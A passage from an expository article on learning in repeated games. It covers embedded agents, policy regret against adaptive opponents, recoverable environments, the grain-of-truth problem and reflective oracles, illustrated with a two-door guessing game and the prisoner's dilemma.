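For any ε above 0, there is then a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. In such an equilibrium, each agent follows an exact best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs differ from the true probability of any future event by at most ε. If all the agents also have the same beliefs over universes, their play comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium, in which no agent expects to gain more than ε by changing its policy.

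The two copies that switch to cooperation in the fourth round satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but so do two copies that defect forever, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agents will cooperate.

A similar result holds when agents don't see everything or don't know what their payoffs will be, but it guarantees much less. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this setting any deterministic policies, however bad, can form a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs. For example, an agent that wrongly believes any departure from its routine would be disastrous will never depart from it, and so will never find out that it was wrong. These beliefs concern the same questions that could not be answered with the six-state model of the hidden bit.

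Ordinary Bayesian agents can fall into this trap too. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may be worse for their agents, which can also treat the departure from routine itself as evidence that they live in a bad universe.

### Correlation without influence

A causal decision theorist will object that the twin's choice is evidence of the agent's choice but not a result of it. Whatever the twin chooses, the agent gets 1 more by defecting. This is the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place.

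Meulemans and colleagues accept that causal decision theory is right for an agent that is separate from the system it models. Its action is then an intervention from outside, and the agent should work out what the intervention would change. But they think an agent inside the universe is different, because its deliberation is part of the universe and nothing outside sets its action. Treating that action as an intervention, they say, would be artificial and would make the agent ignore what its choice reveals about similar agents. Twins that reason causally get 1 each, while twins that reason evidentially get 2 each.

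Conditional probabilities are also a practical choice, because current AI models learn them by predicting what follows what and don't easily allow for interventions.

The causal theorist can agree that the agent is part of the universe and that the twins will act alike. She denies that the agent can infer from this what would have happened if it had acted differently. As in Newcomb's problem, the higher winnings of cooperating twins don't settle the dispute, because she can reply that each would have got 3 by defecting. Observation can't settle it either, since exact copies never act differently from each other.

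A different kind of reasoning could also produce the same behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that assigns a prior of α to the hypothesis that its own move always causes the other player to make the same move. After the same history, this hypothesis is as probable as the identical-twin hypothesis was in the earlier calculation, so the agent starts cooperating in the same round. Its causal belief is false, because the players move at the same time. Meulemans and colleagues think their own agent is better justified, since a universe with identical agents is simple while the copying hypothesis seems contrived.

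Another part of their defence is that agents predict better when they take similarities into account. They prove that beliefs that include these similarities predict at least as well on average as beliefs that treat the policy and the environment as independent. But the average is weighted by the agent's own prior, so the result offers little reassurance if that prior is wrong.

In the two-door game, an agent that treats its own guesses as evidence about which universe it is in can get stuck on the worse door. Suppose the agent plays repeatedly and guesses door 2 whenever the doors seem equally good, but the prize is really behind door 1 nine times out of ten. Its first guess, door 2, makes universe 2 nine times as likely as universe 1. If the prize then turns up behind door 1, this cancels the evidence from the guess, and the agent is back to even odds. If the prize turns up behind door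 2, universe 2 becomes 81 times as likely. The odds therefore never favour universe 1, so the agent guesses door 2 forever and wins one round in ten. An agent that learned only from where the prize was would guess door 1 whenever it had seen the prize there more often, which would soon be almost always.

The convergence theorem doesn't cover this agent, because neither of the universes in the agent's beliefs contains an agent that always guesses door 2. To have a grain of truth, its beliefs would have to include its own policy as well as its environment. This is hard because the policy is a best response to those beliefs, so adding a universe to them may change the policy.

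## Learning what kind of environment one faces

An agent learns about its environment only from the histories that its own policy produces. Suppose it has guessed door 2 in every round so far and has always lost. The placer may simply prefer door 1. A machine may be putting the prize behind whichever door the agent did not guess last time. Or a hostile placer may have noticed the agent's habit. The agent has to change its guesses to tell these apart:

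| | Placer always uses door 1 | Prize goes behind the door not guessed last | Hostile placer who studies the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep guessing door 2 | Never wins | Never wins | Never wins |
| Switch to door 1 for good | Wins every round | Wins once | Wins until she notices |
| Alternate, starting with door 1 | Wins every other round | Wins every round | Wins until she notices |

These tests can make the agent lose rounds it might have won, and a clever placer could lose on purpose for a while to mislead it. There is also no record of what she would have done if she had expected a different policy. Most researchers therefore study how well an agent can do without knowing what kind of environment it faces.

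### Two kinds of regret

Regret compares a learner's results with those of the best single alternative on the same record, even if that alternative would have changed the record. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari therefore propose *policy regret*, which compares the learner's results with what it would have got by playing differently from the start.

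Let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss in round t after actions x₁ to x_t, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be the agent's actual actions. Over T rounds,

- ordinary regret is the expected value of Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y), for the action y that makes it largest, and
- policy regret is the expected value of Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(y, …, y), again for the y that makes it largest.

The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs used earlier, constant defection earns 5 + 99 = 104 and constant cooperation earns 300.

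| | Earned | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The defector has no ordinary regret because tit-for-tat defected in all but the first round, and cooperating against those same moves would have earned only 3. The cooperator has a regret of 200 because defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, although tit-for-tat would actually have defected from the second round on. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts. A learner can even keep its ordinary regret low by repeating an action that makes every choice in the next round equally bad. Arora, Dekel and Tewari remark that such a learner has only learned to make the alternatives look bad.

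An agent's policy regret still depends on which strategies it is compared with. Against the machine that puts the prize behind the door not guessed last time, any constant guess wins at most once. An agent that always guesses door 1 therefore has almost no policy regret compared with other constant guesses, even though alternating would win nearly every round. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes "repeated policy regret", which also compares the agent with strategies that change over time and respond to the history.

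### One early move punished for ever

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can keep its policy regret low in every reactive environment. Suppose the agent's first action is y with probability p. The environment assigns a loss of 0 in the first round. In every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 if the agent's first action was y, and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the agent's expected loss is p(T − 1), whereas any other first action would have led to a total loss of 0.

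With two doors, the agent must choose one of them first with probability at least 1/2, so in some environment of this kind its expected policy regret is at least (T − 1)/2. Its ordinary regret is zero, because both doors give the same loss in any given round.

This environment is fixed because its rule depends only on the agent's actions. It doesn't involve predicting the agent. If one environment punishes choosing door 1 first and another punishes choosing door 2 first, no policy can be sure of doing well in both. The learner can't undo its first move, so it can fail even if nobody wishes it harm.

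Arora, Dekel and Tewari also describe an adversary designed against a standard algorithm, EXP3. The adversary repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 would now choose it. EXP3's probabilities drift towards being equal, so with two actions it ends up losing about 1/2 per round. An agent that stuck to either action would lose much less, because EXP3 would lower the probability of an action that kept producing losses, and the adversary would lower that action's loss to match.

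### Environments with short memories

Learning becomes possible if the environment's reaction depends only on the agent's current action and the m actions before it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari take any algorithm with low ordinary regret and make it repeat each action for a block of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m. After each block, the algorithm receives only the average loss. Once the agent has repeated an action for m rounds, the environment responds as if the agent had always played it. The block's average loss is therefore close to the average loss from playing that action permanently.

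If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the new one is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret over T/τ blocks, multiplied by τ because each block lasts τ rounds. The second covers the m rounds at the start of each block when the environment is still reacting to earlier actions, and the last covers an unfinished block at the end. Longer blocks reduce the second term but leave fewer blocks to learn from. If R(J) grows like √J, the best block length grows like T^(1/3) and policy regret like T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the best blocks last about 100 rounds and policy regret is roughly 10,000(m + 1), ignoring other constants. Arora, Dekel and Tewari did not know whether a better rate was possible.

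Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains policy regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a different class of opponents. The agent and the opponent play a short game repeatedly, and the opponent's policy each time is a fixed function of the agent's last m policies. The agent can learn this function because it stays the same throughout, whereas the earlier result allowed the environment's reactions to change from round to round. Policy regret compares the agent's payoff with what it could have earned by keeping to the best single policy, once the opponent had adjusted to it, so the benchmark is what a Stackelberg leader could earn.

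The algorithm keeps every model that fits the data well enough, adopts the most optimistic one, and follows a single policy until the data rule out that model or a time limit runs out. The time limit doubles with each new policy. Sticking with one policy gives the opponent time to settle, and the loss from these adjustment periods grows only with the logarithm of T. Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on the √T rate, even against an opponent that never reacts, and extends the guarantee to opponents whose memory fades gradually.

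The result requires that observations reveal enough about the hidden state of the game and that the opponent's response change smoothly with the agent's policy. Opponents that play exact best responses often violate the second condition. In the Top-Bottom game, for example, the opponent switches from Right to Left as soon as the agent plays Top more than half the time.

### Environments that forgive mistakes

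An agent can recover from a bad start if its environment has limited memory. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, look for a more general condition. Their agent knows a list of possible environments, and they ask when a single policy can achieve the best long-run average reward in all of them.

Traps make this impossible. Suppose the other player in the prisoner's dilemma either always cooperates or uses *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects for ever. The agent can only find out which by defecting. Constant defection earns the best possible average, 5, against the unconditional cooperator. The best average against grim trigger is 3, but a single defection reduces it to 1, so no policy is best against both.

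Ryabko and Hutter call an environment *recoverable* if the agent can still reach the best average reward after any finite series of mistakes. They call it *value-stable* if the agent can also recover quickly enough that the reward it loses while catching up after k bad actions becomes negligible compared with k as k grows. For example, suppose only the first room of an endless corridor gives a reward. If the agent can return to that room in one step, the environment is value-stable. If it has to walk back one room at a time, the environment is recoverable but not value-stable, because returning from k rooms away takes k steps.

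They prove that one policy can achieve the best average reward in every environment on a list if all the environments are value-stable and the list is countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The policy acts on one hypothesis until its average reward is close to what that hypothesis predicts. It then tries a hypothesis that predicts a higher average, and alternates between the two until the evidence rules one out. These trials don't lower the long-run average because value-stable environments allow quick recovery.

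Slow recovery can make learning impossible even without traps. In Ryabko and Hutter's example, a safe action always pays 1. In one environment, a risky action always pays nothing. In each of the others, the risky action starts to pay 2 once the agent has taken the safe action at least s times and has taken the risky action more times in a row than the safe action in total, where s differs between environments.

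An agent that has taken the safe action 1,000 times must therefore give up about 1,000 rounds to test the risky one. If the test fails, s may just be larger, so the agent has to keep testing for ever or miss the higher reward in some of the environments. Each test brings the agent's average reward down to 1/2 or less.

The list also has to be countable. If the prize could follow any sequence of doors, every deterministic policy would have a sequence on which the policy lost every round, even though each sequence is easy for an agent that knows it.

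Many familiar environments are value-stable, including every finite Markov decision process in which the agent can always get back to every state, such as tit-for-tat. For recoverable environments that are not value-stable, Ryabko and Hutter guarantee only that the agent's average reward comes close to the best again and again, possibly with long periods of poor results in between. If there are traps, some policy can still secure the average reward that would remain available after the worst possible start.

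### Learning about another learner

When the other side is also learning, the agent's list of possible environments has to include that learner. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, updates beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to those beliefs. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the opponents' actual strategies, the players eventually predict future play accurately and play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

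The two-door game shows why a grain of truth helps. Suppose the placer follows a deterministic rule to which the agent gives a prior probability of 1/1,000, and the agent always guesses the door it thinks more likely. Whenever the agent loses, it had given the correct door a probability of at most 1/2, so the result at least doubles the probability it gives the true rule. A win never lowers that probability. Ten doublings would raise 1/1,000 above 1, which is impossible for a probability, so the agent loses at most nine rounds.

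Once each player predicts the others well, a best response to the player's beliefs is nearly a best response to what the others actually do, which is all an approximate equilibrium requires. The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens. Early on, the players may behave like Kadane and Larkey's agent, acting on whatever beliefs they have about each other.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, of players whose beliefs include the strategy their opponent actually uses. Each player expects the other to follow a strategy from a list. Every strategy on the list cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. A player with these beliefs will cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then defect for ever, which is also a strategy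 on the list. Two such players either cooperate for ever or end up defecting for ever.

This no longer holds once tit-for-tat is added to the list. With a discount factor of 0.6, for example, a player who is confident of facing tit-for-tat does best by alternating between defection and cooperation, and that strategy isn't on the list.

### When broad beliefs miss the actual opponent

Players cannot easily avoid this problem by considering a wide enough range of strategies. The two-door game with a hostile placer, which game theorists call matching pennies, illustrates the difficulty.

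Suppose each side thinks the other is equally likely to follow any of four rules: always choose door 1, always choose door 2, alternate starting with door 1, or alternate starting with door 2. Each side cares only about the current round and chooses door 1 when undecided.

| Round | What the agent expects | Guess | What the placer expects | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either door | 1 | Either door | 1 |
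| 2 | Either door | 1 | Either door | 1 |
| 3 | Door 1 for certain | 1 | Door 1 for certain | 2 |

After two rounds, "always door 1" is the only rule that fits what each side has seen. The placer therefore uses door 2 in the third round. None of the agent's four rules produces the placements 1, 1, 2, so the agent has just seen something it thought impossible.

The same difficulty arises with longer lists. Suppose the placer's beliefs cover a list of deterministic guessing rules, and the agent's beliefs include, for each guessing rule on the list, a placement rule that computes the next guess and uses the other door. If the agent's own policy were on the list, the agent would give positive probability to a placement rule that beats its policy in every round. But the doubling argument shows that the agent can lose only a limited number of rounds against any rule to which it gives positive probability.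 Its policy therefore can't be on the placer's list.

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) proves that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough in a particular sense, each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because these players don't meet its condition. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), Nachbar shows that for a large class of games, no beliefs can meet three conditions together. Roughly, the conditions are that the players can learn any strategy in the set they consider, that this set contains a good response to their beliefs, and that it includes simple variations on its members.

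Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) shows why a rational agent may be unwilling to choose by tossing a fair coin, even though this would make its choice unpredictable. Suppose a prize is worth 1.02 to the agent if it is behind door 2 and 1 if it is behind door 1. The agent is then willing to toss a coin only if it thinks the probability that the prize is behind door 2 is exactly 1/2.02. If chance sets the extra value of door 2 and can pick any number in some range, the agent's forecasts will almost certainly never match the required probability, so it will always prefer one of the doors.

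The same goes for a placer whose payoffs vary slightly. If she had learned to predict the agent, she would be almost sure of its guess and would use the other door. But if the agent had also learned to predict her, it would guess that door, so they can't both predict correctly. Foster and Young conclude that in some games perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other just by watching what the others do.

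Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar requires more than is necessary for convergence. Players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the class. This weaker condition is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. When the placer is friendly, for example, neither side has reason to avoid being predicted.

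### Reflective oracles

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues solve it with a device called a *reflective oracle*.

The construction starts with computer programs that can toss coins. If each player's program predicted the other by simulating it, the simulations would nest forever. Instead, each program can consult an oracle, which answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" T may itself consult the oracle, even about T.

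That creates a version of the liar paradox. A program can ask the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. If the answer is yes, it outputs 0, and if the answer is no, it outputs 1, so both answers are false. A reflective oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below, but it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. Here p is 1/2. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

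Some programs run forever without producing output. The oracle's answers distribute the missing probability among the possible outputs, so every program defines a complete strategy. One program can find another's output probabilities to any precision by querying the oracle with different values of p.

The class consists of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can follow. One can number these programs, give each a positive prior probability, and compute the resulting forecasts with another program that has access to the oracle.

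It remains to show that the class contains a best response. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of two actions under the player's beliefs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V₂ − V₁ + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. It takes action 2 if the answer is yes and action 1 if it is no. When one action is better, the oracle has to pick it out, and when they are tied, a random answer does no harm. This is a best response, and a program with access to the oracle can follow it, so it belongs to the class.

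Suppose both sides know each other's programs in a single round of the two-door game. The agent guesses door 2 if the oracle reports that the placer is more likely than not to use it. The placer uses door 1 if the oracle reports that the agent is more likely than not to guess door 2. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both sides choose each door with probability 1/2, for the same reason that the game has only one equilibrium.

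*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this class to meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in full. In any computable repeated game that the players know, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over the class eventually play almost as in an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues had stated a similar result without a full proof, and thought that each player had to know that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues show that players don't need to know this.

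The argument against broad beliefs at the two doors assumed deterministic rules, so it fails here. A placer can still run the agent's program and use the other door, but when the program depends on a random answer, her run may give a different result from the agent's, so she wins only half the time. In Nachbar's terms, the class violates a further condition, which Wyeth and colleagues call purity, that every random strategy in the class must have a suitable deterministic counterpart.

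Wyeth and colleagues give two reasons why Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply. The class excludes payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also make two actions exactly equal in value, because its treatment of programs that never finish affects the players' forecasts. This answers the argument, but it seems a weak basis for expecting real players to randomise, since it relies on an oracle that adjusts their beliefs to produce that equality.

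### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a second program could use it to compute the oracle's answer about that second program's behavior, then deterministically do the opposite.

Leike and colleagues prove, however, that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. At stage k, their program looks for answers to the first k questions, rounding each probability to a multiple of 1/2^k. It checks whether the answers are consistent by running each program in those questions for k steps. If it can't extend its current answers to the next stage, it goes back and tries others. It revises its answers only finitely many times at each stage, so they eventually settle.

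The players also need to use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can disagree. With a friendly placer, one oracle might have both players use door 1 and another might have both use door 2. Two players who consulted different oracles could each expect a match and never get one. Sharing an oracle therefore gives the players from the start part of what they might have been expected to learn. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for people in general, but speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

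### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth isn't enough if the players also have to learn the rules of the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues that fits the two doors, the placer always uses door 1 and the agent repeats the guesses 1, 1, 2, so the agent wins two rounds in three. Both could do better, but each is caught in the trap described earlier. Each expects disaster if it departs from its routine, so it never does and never learns otherwise.

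*Thompson sampling* avoids this kind of deadlock. The agent picks one environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that environment for a while before picking again. It therefore sometimes acts on hypotheses that it thinks unlikely. If all the players do this over the class of environments that programs with the oracle can generate, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response approaches 1 in any computable game. The players don't have to know that they have opponents, because the game and the other players' policies together form a single environment for each of them.

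This doesn't contradict the impossibility result about policy regret, because Wyeth and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, whereas policy regret compares it with the best policy from the start. An agent that defects once to test grim trigger, and then defects for ever, counts as optimal by the first standard because it can no longer do any better. But in almost every round it gets 2 less than it would have got by following the best policy from the start.

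Reflective oracles can also help an agent predict itself. Wyeth and colleagues construct an agent that is uncertain about its own future policy. At each step, it takes the action that would be best if its later actions followed its predictions. The oracle lets it form these predictions without simulating itself.

Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles for their agents, which have beliefs about whole universes. The oracles let a prior that covers all computable universes also include the universe that the agents' own policies produce. This gives the agents the grain of truth that the convergence theorem assumes.
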